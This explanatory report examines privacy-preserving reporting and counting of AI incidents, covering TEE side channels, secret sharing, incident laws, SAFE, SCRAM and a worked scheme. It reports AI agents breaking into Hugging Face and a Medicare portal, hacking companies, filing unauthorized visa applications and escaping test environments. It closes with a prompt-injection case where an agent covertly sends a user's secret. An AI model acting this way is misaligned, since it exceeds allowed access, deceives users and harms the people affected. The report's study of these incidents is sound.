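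Recorder's developers could also have a model in the TEE grade the app's summaries for accuracy. That would be much closer to counting failures than sorting topics is. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest this but report no grades.

### Watching a sealed processor from outside

The operator of a TEE can't read its memory directly, but can observe which parts of memory a program uses and when. These indirect signals are called *side channels*. In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) tested side channels on Google's counting code, which Google had used to find new words for its phone keyboard, Gboard.

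The program keeps one table entry for each different value that people report, then goes through the entries and adds noise. Suppose the operator submits 99 fake reports with code 1, and then Ana's real one. The program goes through one entry if Ana also reported code 1, and two if she didn't. The noise hides this difference in the published total but not in the program's activity. In a simplified version of the code, an automated classifier distinguished the two cases every time.

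Zhang and colleagues tried adding about 200 dummy entries to the table. This hid the number of entries, but the operator could still learn Ana's value earlier, when the program added her report to the table. With a fixed list of 50 incident codes, the program could avoid much of the problem by updating all 50 entries for every report. That doesn't work when the list is open-ended, as it was for new words.

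Language models are harder to protect. Before a model processes a text, it looks up each word or part of a word in a table, and the pattern of lookups depends on the text. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used this pattern to reconstruct prompts processed inside Intel's TEE. On average, the reconstructions were 94.2% similar to the originals for Gemma 3, the model family that sorts Recorder's transcripts, and 91.5% for Llama 3.2. Recorder used AMD processors, so the attack doesn't apply to it directly, but Cheu and colleagues were planning to add Intel's TEE to run larger models. Hornetz and colleagues also built a lookup method whose pattern is the same for every text, and it slowed the model only a little.

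The chip makers leave these problems to software developers. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says developers can mitigate the attack inside the TEE by following its guidelines, and AMD's *SNPeek* classifies the techniques in that study as already known.

Attackers with physical access can do more. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers attached a device to the wiring between processor and memory and extracted secret signing keys. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of such attacks outside research. AMD announced no fix because its guarantees don't cover physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and Intel took the same position (*TEE.fail*, 2025). This gap is serious here because the TEE should keep Google out, and Google has physical access to its own servers.

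Cheu and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their system did not yet protect against side channels. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new ones, which is why the SafetyCore design keeps reports encrypted even inside the TEE. Someone who could see all of the TEE's memory would find masked reports and a final total.

However, this solution works only for addition. A language model needs unencrypted text, so Recorder's transcripts must still be decrypted inside the TEE, where a side channel could expose them. An institute that wants the stronger protection needs phones to assign a code to each of their own incidents.

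### Whom the reporter has to trust

| | Two aggregators | Recorder (2025) | SafetyCore (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must not collude | The two operators | Google and the chip maker | Google and half or more of the committee |
| What the TEE does | Not needed | Keeps transcripts secret | Proves which code runs |
| If the TEE fails | No effect | Google could read transcripts | Reports stay encrypted if the committees do their job |

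The last entry depends on whether a committee, as well as the TEE, checks that the sum includes everyone. Gascón and Raykova explain that attestation proves the protocol is running correctly, but they don't say whether the committee makes this check. If only the TEE did, someone who broke it could ask the committee to unlock a "sum" of one report, and the noise might be the only protection left.

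If a fifth of all eligible phones were fake and the system drew 100 committee members at random, the chance that at least half would be fake would be less than one in a billion. But that calculation doesn't apply if Google can choose the members. Bell-Clark and colleagues leave the selection method open, so an institute would want the draw to use a public source of randomness.

Even if the committee's phones are drawn fairly, they all run Google's software. ISRG's staff could refuse an improper request from Mozilla, but a phone automatically runs its software. Google publishes its server code and records software versions in public logs, which makes secret changes risky as long as somebody outside the company keeps checking. Two aggregators seem easier to trust if an institute can find an independent partner. Google's approach is more attractive otherwise, and using both would be better than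 using either alone.

### What a phone can notice by itself

A phone can reliably count events that its software records anyway. For SafetyCore, these could include each warning shown and whether the user then opened the picture or blocked the sender. For an AI agent, they could include a deleted folder, a payment, or a tool call without the user's permission. A few simple rules are enough to assign these events incident codes.

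It is much harder to tell what an event means. Someone who opens a blurred picture may know that the warning was wrong, or may just want to see the picture. Gascón and Raykova give the example of users ignoring suggested replies that are socially awkward. A phone can count how many suggestions users ignore, but not how many of those were awkward.

When the classifier misses a nude picture, there is no event to count. Suppose phones receive 1,000 nude pictures and SafetyCore flags 900 of them, along with 50 harmless ones. The phones report 950 warnings. Even if users somehow confirmed which warnings were right, Google would learn only that 900 of the 950 were, or about 95%. The true positive rate, the share of nude pictures that SafetyCore caught, is 90%. If the phones had received 1,300 nude pictures and SafetyCore had flagged the same 900, the rate would be about 69%, but the phones would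 have reported the same numbers.

Phones could estimate the misses by running a slower, more accurate classifier on a random sample of unflagged pictures and counting the disagreements. The pictures would never leave the phone, but the two classifiers might make the same mistakes. The results would also describe only the people who use the feature, which is on by default for teenagers and off for adults.

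Bad advice and false statements by an AI assistant are even harder to count, because only another model could detect them automatically, and its errors can hide rare incidents. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful answer, and a classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it finds 90 of the 100 harmful answers and raises about 10,000 false alarms. If the number of harmful answers doubled, the count would rise by only 90, less than the random variation in false alarms, which is about 100.

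## Reports from a handful of AI companies: incident laws, SAFE and SCRAM

An AI company can collect much more information about a failure than a phone can, because it keeps its agents' logs and has staff to investigate them. But its report is harder to hide, because only a few companies build the most capable models, while a phone's report can be one among millions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI controls in September 2026 (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). If those six were the only reporters, each would have an anonymity set of six.

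In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models had carried it out, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Another OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system. After discovering this, OpenAI took a month to tell the government, and did so by writing to a public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

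### What the laws and exchanges ask for

By late 2026, there were several places to report such an incident, or soon would be.

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | Who can learn the reporter's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models must; anyone may | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, whether it involved internal use of a model | The state's Office of Emergency Services and agencies it shares the report with |
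| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Incidents that fit nearly the same definition as California's, within 72 hours | The state |
| New York attorney general's portal | AI workers | Unsafe conduct | The attorney general's office |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Relevant information about serious incidents and possible fixes | The EU's AI Office |
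| US federal guidance (voluntary) | Developers that train and test advanced agents | Incidents and near misses | Three federal agencies |
| SAFE (draft) | Member organisations | Incidents and some near misses, with evidence kept on file | SAFE, affected organisations and often the public |
| FLARE-AI (demo) | Anyone | Six required fields, up to 30 in all | Nobody, if the reporter prefers |

SB 53 is the most specific about what a report must contain. The text on Counsel Stack, a legal website, lists the four items in the table. None of them is the developer's name, but a developer has to identify itself to show that it has met its 15-day deadline. The state office Cal OES promises confidentiality on its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the law exempts reports from public records requests. The office may still pass them to the legislature,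 the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

The law applies only to "critical safety incidents". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the main kinds, such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

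From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. This is the closest any of these schemes comes to a public count. But officials read each report before they remove the names.

New York and Illinois will give developers less time than California, but their definitions are just as narrow. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition in any of the three states. Matias and Zhang note that New York's law also creates an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the rules. *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports* (Laguerre, 2026) describes the attorney general's portal, where workers can report unsafe conduct confidentially. These reports are accusations, so somebody has to read and investigate them.

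OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which considered the disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the AI Act required a report, because the attack caused no death, injury or serious damage to property.

The US federal process began in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. The day after his appointment, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency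 CISA published voluntary guidance in which they asked developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and find the root cause.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, is an industry proposal from the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, a member would send SAFE a confidential incident report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and keep the prompts, tool calls, identities and credentials involved. Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance in August 2026.

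FLARE-AI is an open-source form that accepts reports about any AI system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymity. The FLARE-AI form stores nothing on a server. The reporter can download the finished report and send it on, or have FLARE-AI deliver it to several developers, agencies and databases at once. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) reports that only a few organisations had agreed to receive these deliveries as of July 2026.

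Sending one report to several recipients saves reporters a lot of work but complicates counting. If three recipients each add the same report to their totals, the combined total counts one failure three times. Aggregators that hold only shares cannot spot these duplicates the way people who read the reports can. The systems also use different lists of incident types, so their totals may not be comparable.

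Each of these schemes is meant to collect details of what happened in a particular case, so a count alone would not be enough. None of them appears to use secret sharing. FLARE-AI lets people leave out their names, while the others rely on rules about who may read a report.

### How NASA removes names

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. A pilot who reports to NASA gives a name and phone number on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and can call the pilot about anything unclear. They then return the strip with a date stamp, keep no copy of the name, and remove identifying details before adding the account to a public database.

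The pilot keeps the stamped strip as proof of having reported, because the aviation regulator waives certain penalties for pilots who promptly report an accidental violation. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official and pilot, used the system after clipping restricted airspace in California. He explains in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction, so he thought he was cleared to enter when the controller had told him to remain clear.

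A count would have recorded one more airspace violation. Only Accascina's account could show that two similar phrases were easy to confuse over a bad radio link, and NASA could call him if the account was incomplete. Secret sharing hides who sent a report, so the recipient can't contact the sender for missing details.

The model may not work well for AI companies. One of Accascina's readers, Justin Philip Flores, doubted that lawmakers would offer them immunity. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a violation on their screens. A pilot therefore has good reason to report it, while an AI company may be the only one that knows about its incident. Accascina objects that SAFE's own members would run it, with no neutral public body in NASA's role. SAFE also offers no immunity. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* quotes the draft as saying that regulators and affected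 parties "retain their legal rights".

Removing names also protects companies less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots could have misheard a controller in California, but only a few companies could have sent a report about a model that filed 20 visa applications during a test.

### Attribution and the fear of blame

GovAI wants incident reports to lead to investigations. Its brief recommends that developers report near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Its main evidence is that the public learned of recent incidents only through researchers, government testers and the companies involved, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

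Supporters of confidential reporting worry that such detailed reports will make companies less candid. As Hoefer explains, a useful report covers what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Companies can also be criticized even when they report an incident soon after discovering it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police complained about the delay of roughly two months.

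But confidentiality alone does not produce complete data. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced figures that could not be compared. It recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE had met "very little pushback" even without legal protection. But Soriano supports the proposal, and his remark is weak evidence about companies that have not joined.

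The two positions are closer than they seem, because GovAI also recommends a trial of safe harbors, which would shield companies that report early and candidly. Investigators can also sometimes attribute an agent's actions without naming the reporter. If Ana reports that a company's agent deleted her files, they can trace the agent to the company without learning who she is. The positions conflict when a company reports its own agent, because identifying the agent then identifies the reporter.

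The case for attribution seems stronger for serious incidents than for near misses. After a serious incident, somebody has to find the cause and check that the company has fixed it, and the victims often know who was responsible anyway. A near miss may have no victim and may be unknown outside the company.

### Could a count of near misses serve both sides?

The federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Suppose companies submitted monthly counts of near misses as shares, using codes such as "agent left its test environment and a safeguard stopped it". Regulators would see from the totals whether escapes were becoming more common and which safeguards were stopping them, but a plaintiff could not sue anyone on the basis of those totals.

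Each company could keep its own logs, so the evidence GovAI wants would still exist if a serious incident were investigated. The pooled total would also remove the disadvantage of being the only company to disclose its failures. A company that searched hard for near misses and found 40 would not look worse than a competitor that barely searched and found four.

That same feature makes the total hard to trust. Aggregators can test only whether a number is within the allowed range, so they can't tell whether a zero means that nothing went wrong or that nobody checked. One company might also count the 20 visa applications as one event while another counts 20, and two careful engineers could disagree about which risks were reasonably foreseeable.

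An auditor could check a company's figure against its logs. The company would need to keep the random numbers it used to make its shares and later reveal them to show what it had submitted. The aggregators would have to keep a fingerprint of each share so that the company couldn't later claim to have submitted a different figure. But a court could order the company to reveal the same numbers, so they would stay confidential only if the law protected them.

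DAP's aggregators reject late reports because a revised total would reveal them. It would therefore be safer to count each event, including one discovered late like the Philadelphia tip, in the month when the company discovers it.

Regulators could therefore use counts to decide where to look, but GovAI's other aims would still require written reports. If escapes from test environments doubled, a regulator could not tell from the total why this had happened or which company to ask, so it would have to question every company.

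### Five companies and one total

Suppose five companies had 3, 0, 7, 2 and 4 near misses last year, and the collector publishes the total of 16. The first four can add up their own figures, get 12, and conclude that the fifth had 4. Better encryption would not prevent this, because they need only the published total and their own figures.

A company's count can be exposed even if no companies conspire. Several AI companies published accounts of their own incidents in 2026, and if four of the five published their counts, any reader could subtract them from the total to find the fifth. A company can also subtract its own count from the total, as Ben could in the three-person example. If only two companies use a certain type of agent, each can work out the other's exact count for it this way.

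Adding noise works poorly with so few reporters. With an ε of 1, the collector needs typical noise of about 1.4 to hide a single near miss. The total is still useful, but the other four companies can estimate that the fifth had roughly three to five near misses. To hide a company's entire figure, the noise has to cover the largest number it could have reported. If the limit is 20 near misses per company, the typical noise is about 28, which is larger than the total. With a million users who each send at most one report, typical noise of about 1.4 would hide every user's report and hardly affect the count.

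Even a noiseless, uncorrected total of one can reveal its source if the incident is distinctive. A count of one under "agent submitted forms to a government" would mean little to most people, but State Department officials who had seen the visa applications might recognise the incident. Similarly, if only one incident in California's yearly report meets the threshold, removing the company's name will probably not hide its identity from anyone who follows the news.

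### SCRAM: pooling the costs of cyberattacks

Companies have pooled figures like these before. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, a 2011 proposal, used secret sharing to calculate the risk in the whole financial system while each firm kept its own figures private. Researchers at MIT later applied a related idea to cyberattacks and tested it with real companies. Their system, which de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020) introduced in *SCRAM*, uses *homomorphic encryption*, a form of encryption that allows a computer to calculate with numbers it can't read. It works in four steps:

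1. Every firm fills in the same spreadsheet with its number of incidents, its losses and the defences that failed.
2. The firm's software encrypts the spreadsheet and sends it to a central server.
3. The server adds up the matching cells from all the spreadsheets without decrypting them.
4. Each firm uses its own secret key to help unlock the totals. Nobody can read anything unless every firm takes part.

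In SCRAM, all the participants form the committee that unlocks the total, whereas Google's Willow protocol uses a committee of phones. Nobody can unlock a firm's figures without its help, so the firm doesn't have to trust two aggregators to stay independent. It does have to make sure that what it helps to unlock is the total. One firm can also block the result by refusing or dropping out, which is tolerable with 25 companies but would be unworkable with a million phones.

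The first test involved seven large companies with an average of 50,000 employees, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. A later paper by members of the team gives the number of companies as six. The companies entered 50 security incidents. Three kinds of failure had each cost them more than $1 million in total: not stopping malware, letting attackers communicate through unauthorised ports, and not managing logs properly.

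The result for ports was surprising because every company had said it blocked them. A company can't learn from its own records that a defence everyone relies on is failing across the industry. A similar pool of AI incident reports might reveal that test environments are failing across the industry too, even though developers believe they are sealed.

The MIT team has since run larger studies. *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (Baral, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 83 municipalities to calculate how often attacks happened and what they cost. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) shows how a town can use the results. A town with average defences has a 1.6% chance of an incident each year and an average loss of $157,688 per incident, so its expected loss is about $2,500 a year. If its defences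 are 30% weaker than average, the expected loss rises to about $12,000.

The town can make this comparison privately, which gives it a reason to contribute. AI companies might also be more willing to join a pool if they could compare their own rate of near misses with the average. They may want proof first, since many of the firms that MIT approached asked to see the results of the first calculation before they would contribute, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*.

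SCRAM's privacy also makes mistakes hard to find. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that one firm in the first test entered its data in the wrong format, and the researchers could not inspect individual entries and correct them. In *Mind the Gap*, a later study of 25 firms, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues had the software check each spreadsheet before upload. Such checks can catch a badly formatted number, but not one that is wrong because the firm misunderstood the question.

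### When the totals give a firm away

The study of 25 firms produced 161 figures, including the number of incidents, the total loss, the losses linked to each of 22 defences, and the number of incidents in each of five cost ranges. Each figure is harmless by itself, but together they can reveal a great deal.

Suppose there were only two incidents, one costing between $5,000 and $50,000 and the other more than $5 million. If the total loss is $9.03 million, the larger incident must have cost between $8.98 million and $9.025 million. SCRAM divides the loss from each incident equally among the defences that failed. If three defences have losses of $3 million each and a fourth has $30,000, the larger incident was evidently the one in which the first three failed. Anyone who knows from the news which firm suffered a major attack can use these figures to work out what it cost and which of the firm's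 defences failed.

*Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, made this kind of reasoning systematic. He treated the published figures as equations and used linear programming, a standard method for finding values that satisfy many conditions at once. This revealed sensitive information about individual participants, even though SCRAM's encryption had worked as intended. Magrefty also found that existing privacy methods were inadequate for such small groups.

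One method he proposes turns numbers into yes-or-no questions, such as "Did you have more than three incidents?", and uses *randomised response*. In the classic version, each firm secretly tosses a coin. If it lands on heads, the firm answers truthfully. Otherwise, it tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. Any answer could have come from the second toss, so even someone who learns every answer can't be sure of any firm's true answer. The collector can still estimate the true number of yeses, because it knows how many the coins produce on average.

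The accuracy depends heavily on the size of the group:

| Participants | Typical error in the estimated number of yeses | As a share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 39% |
| 25 | 4 | 17% |
| 83 | 8 | 10% |
| 120 | 9 | 8% |

With five companies, the true count could easily be one or five when the estimate is three, so the estimate is nearly useless. Magrefty's other proposal groups similar values and publishes a summary of each group. This keeps the general pattern of the data, but there is little to group with only five companies.

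A pool of AI incidents would therefore work better if it included the many companies that use agents as well as the few that train the models. More than 120 organisations back the SAFE proposal. If they all contributed, one organisation's count could be worked out only if all the others combined their counts and subtracted them from the total, and a yes-or-no question would give a reasonably accurate answer. SAFE could begin with a few common near misses and publish one yearly total for each, without breaking the totals down by model or industry.

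## A worked scheme: one million users of an AI assistant

A pool of 120 organisations hides each contribution better than a pool of five. A popular AI assistant has far more users than that, so it is close to the best case for secret-shared counting. Nobody has built the illustrative design below, and its figures are calculated from published speeds and stated assumptions.

A safety institute wants weekly totals for one assistant with a million users. Its list has 4,096 incident codes, made up of 64 kinds of incident under each of 64 combinations of model version and tool. A privacy charity and a university run the two aggregators, and a network company runs a proxy that removes addresses. The scheme works as follows:

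1. Software on the device gives a code to each incident it recognises, and users can add others from a menu.
2. Once a day, at a time chosen in advance, the device makes a pair of DPF keys. They mark the code with a 1 if an incident is waiting, and with a 0 otherwise. If several incidents are waiting, the device sends one a day.
3. The device attaches an anonymous token, encrypts each key for its aggregator, and sends everything through the proxy.
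4. The aggregators check the keys, add them to a running table and delete them.
5. Once a week, the aggregators add noise to the table and send their shares of it to the institute.

The totals are meant to show which problems to investigate. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems in which people report problems with a particular AI system and patterns in the reports trigger action. The proposal is modeled partly on the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, where officials investigate a particular vaccine and side effect when they receive an unusually high number of reports about that pair.

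### Who can see what

| Who | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| Proxy | Which devices use the assistant, and when they send |
| Charity | How many messages arrived, with one unreadable key for each |
| University | The same |
| Institute | The noisy totals |
| Proxy and charity | Which device sent which key, but not what the key contains |
| Proxy and university | The same, if they can match messages by time |
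| Proxy and institute | A list of devices and the noisy totals, with no link between them |
| Charity and university | The code in every message, but not who sent it |
| Either aggregator and institute | Noisy totals, possibly for a group of messages they have selected |
| Proxy, charity and university | Who reported what |

Connecting Ana with her report therefore takes three organisations. The assistant's developer is not in the table, but it wrote the app and could secretly copy each report before the device encrypts it, so outsiders need to be able to inspect that part of the app. If the assistant runs on the developer's servers, the developer may also have a record of the incident, though not of who reported it.

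To protect its user even if all three organisations colluded, a device would have to add its own noise before sending anything. *Differential Privacy Mechanisms for DAP* (Chen, McMillan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the device randomly flips some entries in its row of zeros and ones. With an ε of 3, it would flip about 5% of them. By the paper's formula, a week's seven million messages would then give each total a typical error of about 620, so even a code with 400 reports would be lost in the noise. The institute therefore has to rely on independent operators.

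### A day's traffic

A DPF key for 4,096 entries takes 219 bytes. If two keys, the encryption overhead, a token and the data for checking the keys add up to 1 kilobyte, the proxy forwards 1 gigabyte a day, at about 12 messages a second. Each device sends 365 kilobytes a year, less than a typical photo.

Asi and colleagues measured 66 nanoseconds per generator call on a laptop. At that speed, each aggregator needs four and a half minutes on one processor to expand a day's keys. Adding the results to the running table takes about four billion additions, or a second or two at one clock cycle each. Checking the keys probably takes longer than expanding them. If it takes ten times as long as expanding and adding combined, one processor would finish the day's work in about 50 minutes.

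At this size, the institute could manage without function secret sharing. Prio3, which Divvi Up already runs, would need roughly 70 kilobytes per message, or 26 megabytes per device a year, and most people wouldn't notice that either. In the busiest weeks that Jones and Geoghegan report, Divvi Up handled 64 times as many messages as this design would produce. If the institute needed to start quickly, it could use Prio3 first and switch to DPFs when its list grows.

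### Which counts survive the noise

With ε = 1, the scheme adds *Laplace noise* of scale 1 to each of the 4,096 totals. This noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the probability that it exceeds *t* is ½e^(−t) for *t* ≥ 0. Its standard deviation is about 1.4.

*Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011) gives this as a basic example of a differentially private count. If one of Ana's messages changes from null to real, one total rises by 1. Shifting the Laplace curve by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e, the limit for an ε of 1. This ε of 1 applies to whether she reported. Replacing one code with another changes two totals, so the ε for which code she reported is 2. Chen, McMillan and colleagues use this second comparison as their standard definition. An institute that wanted an ε of 1 for it would have to double the noise.

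Most codes will be empty in an ordinary week, so their published totals will be pure noise. The expected number of empty codes with totals above *t* is 4,096 × ½e^(−t), which equals 1 when *t* is about 7.6. If the institute investigates every code with a total above 7.6, it will follow about one false lead a week.

That calculation assumes that noise is added only once, but in Divvi Up's software each aggregator adds its own (Cook, 2024, *Combining Privacy Preserving Telemetry with Differential Privacy*). The total then contains two draws of noise, which raises the cut-off for one false lead a week to about 9.4.

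| True reports in a week | Chance of passing 7.6 (noise added once) | Chance of passing 9.4 (noise added twice) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 99.4% | 92% |
| 400 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

The code with three reports does not appear in the published results. The code with 12 nearly always appears, although its published total could easily be 10 or 14. If the noise is added once, the published total for the code with 400 is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time, which is far more accurate than needed.

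The aggregators could avoid the second draw by generating the noise together. Cook describes a proposal in which they jointly toss many coins and add up the results, with each aggregator holding only a share of each result. Neither learns the noise, so neither can subtract it from the published total. This takes extra rounds of communication, which might require a change to DAP. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) assumes a similar arrangement, in which the servers compute the answer, generate the noise and add it before anyone sees the result.

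Waiting a second week to see whether a code passes again removes nearly all false leads. The chance that some empty code passes 7.6 in two given consecutive weeks is about one in 4,096, so this would happen about once in 79 years. A code with 12 reports every week would have an almost 99% chance of passing both times. The institute could look at new codes informally after one week and commit staff after two.

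### Merging codes

Suppose the 12 reports are split evenly over four model versions, three under each. The institute would probably see none of them. If the aggregators add the four rows together before they add noise, the total is 12 and the failure becomes visible again. The institute no longer gets a breakdown by version, but the reporters stay just as anonymous.

The institute can also add up published totals itself, but this adds up their noise too. The typical error is 2.8 instead of 1.4 for four codes, and 11.3 for all 64 versions and tools under one kind of incident. Low totals are still worth keeping because they might be informative when added together. The system in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) adds noise to each count and then removes any count below a minimum, which prevents readers from mistaking noise for incidents but loses this information. The noise already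 protects the reporters, so the institute could receive all the totals and publish only the high ones.

The aggregators could instead release both detailed and merged totals, each with its own noise. To keep the overall ε at 1, they would have to use an ε of ½ for each set, which doubles the noise. The cut-off for the detailed codes would rise to 15.2, and a code with 12 reports would pass it only 10% of the time. But because there are only 64 merged totals, their cut-off would be 6.9, which 12 reports would pass 96% of the time. This seems a reasonable choice for new failures, where noticing the problem matters more than knowing the version straight away.

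### Devices that send only when something happens

Nearly all of these messages are null, but the devices send them because sending only the real ones would identify the senders. If 500 devices had an incident in a given week, the proxy would have a list of exactly those 500, and an employer watching its own network could see which of its staff had reported.

Sending occasional null reports gives only limited protection. Suppose each device sends a null report on a random 1% of days but sends real reports immediately. On an average day, the proxy sees about 10,000 null reports and 71 real ones. A device that sends a message is 100 times as likely to have had an incident as a device chosen at random.

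The remedy is to hold real reports until the next scheduled message. Geoghegan and colleagues recommend sending at regular intervals that don't depend on the value being reported. This uses bandwidth and delays reports by about half a day on average, but doesn't reduce anonymity. Scheduled sending doesn't help when the incident stops the device from sending. If an agent wipes Ana's laptop, the proxy may detect the missing message, and the report may be lost too.

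### A hundred fake accounts

Someone with 100 accounts can send 700 messages a week. If all 700 mark the same code, that code overtakes the genuine code with 400 reports. The aggregators' checks can't detect this, and the noise is much too small to change the order.

Fake accounts can only push totals up, because each report adds 0 or 1. A developer can't use them to hide its failures, but a competitor could use them to make the developer's product look dangerous. Fake accounts also reveal little about honest users, because an attacker who subtracts the 700 messages it knows is still left with a noisy total of almost seven million others.

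Anonymous tokens limit only what each account can send. Changing to one message a week would reduce the attack from 700 reports to 100, but would also slow reporting. The token issuer could also require a payment card or identity document. It would then hold a list of the real names of everyone able to report, though not of those who did, and people who didn't want to be on that list would be excluded. No remedy is complete, so the institute should treat a sudden rise as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

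### One event reported by 50 people

If an agent deletes a folder shared by 50 colleagues, all 50 devices may report it. The total then correctly counts affected users but overcounts events. The simplest remedy is to label it clearly as a count of users, which does not reduce anonymity.

The devices could attach the same tag, derived from the folder's name and the time, so that the aggregators can recognise duplicates and count each event once. But anyone who knew the folder could compute the tag and find the group. If an aggregator did this, the anonymity set for those reports would fall from a million to 50.

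It would be better for only the device that ran the agent to report the event. This preserves anonymity, but the count then depends on one person, who may have the most reason to keep quiet. Alternatively, if the devices know that fifty people shared the folder, each can report one fiftieth of an event. The aggregators would then have to accept fractions and check that each one is within the allowed range.

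The noise that hides one person's report is too small to hide an event that many people report. Fifty people reporting together can change a total by 50, and noise with a typical size of 1.4 can't conceal that. If only one company uses a certain tool, the public can infer from a jump of 50 under that tool's code that something happened at that company. They still can't tell from the jump whether Ana was among those who reported it.

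### One person with 50 events

The opposite problem is a user whose agent fails 50 times. That user's device would send one real report a day for more than seven weeks. Seven reports a week from one person would often push an otherwise empty code close to the cut-off, and sometimes past it.

The person also loses privacy. Each real report adds 1 to the total ε, so *k* reports can change the probability of a published result by a factor of up to e^k. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that there is a 1% chance that Ana has been reporting a certain failure:

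| Real reports from Ana | Largest change in the odds | Highest possible suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

Real use can come close to these worst cases. If Ana is the only person who uses a certain tool and she reports the same failure every week for 50 weeks, the noise in the average weekly count falls to about 0.2, which makes an average of 1 easy to distinguish from 0.

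According to a draft from the IETF, the internet standards body behind DAP, differential privacy depends on limiting what each participant contributes. DAP's basic limit only prevents the aggregators from counting the same report twice, so Ana's device has to enforce its own limit, such as one real report a week. This is enough to protect her, because a device that exceeds its limit weakens only its own user's privacy, although it can still inflate the count.

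With a weekly limit, the institute learns how many devices had a problem but not how many problems they had. Separate codes for "once", "2 to 9 times" and "10 times or more" could recover some of that information. A device that reported an incident every week would still accumulate an ε of 52 over a year. A yearly limit of five reports would cap ε at 5, but the users with the most failures would then disappear from the statistics after five weeks.

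The device also has to remember whether it has already reported, and someone who inspects it might find that record, which matters on a work laptop or a shared computer. *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics* (Feldman, McMillan and colleagues, 2025) shows how to hide the record. The device starts each period with an encrypted 0 that it can't decrypt itself. After each step, it replaces this with an encrypted 1 if the event has happened. Otherwise, it scrambles the encrypted value so that it looks new but still has the same content. At the end of the period, it sends the encrypted value.

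Someone who inspects the device before and after Ana uses it sees two different encrypted values either way. Feldman and colleagues prove that hiding the record with noise alone increases the error by a factor on the order of √T over *T* steps, while encryption avoids this increase. Their method counts one kind of event, so counting 4,096 codes would require either an encrypted value for each code or a new design.

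### Incidents that nobody notices

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a failure that a user would have no reason to report. A user tells an agent a secret and asks the agent not to share it. Later, the user asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address and not mention doing so. The agent sends the secret and replies with only the opening hours.

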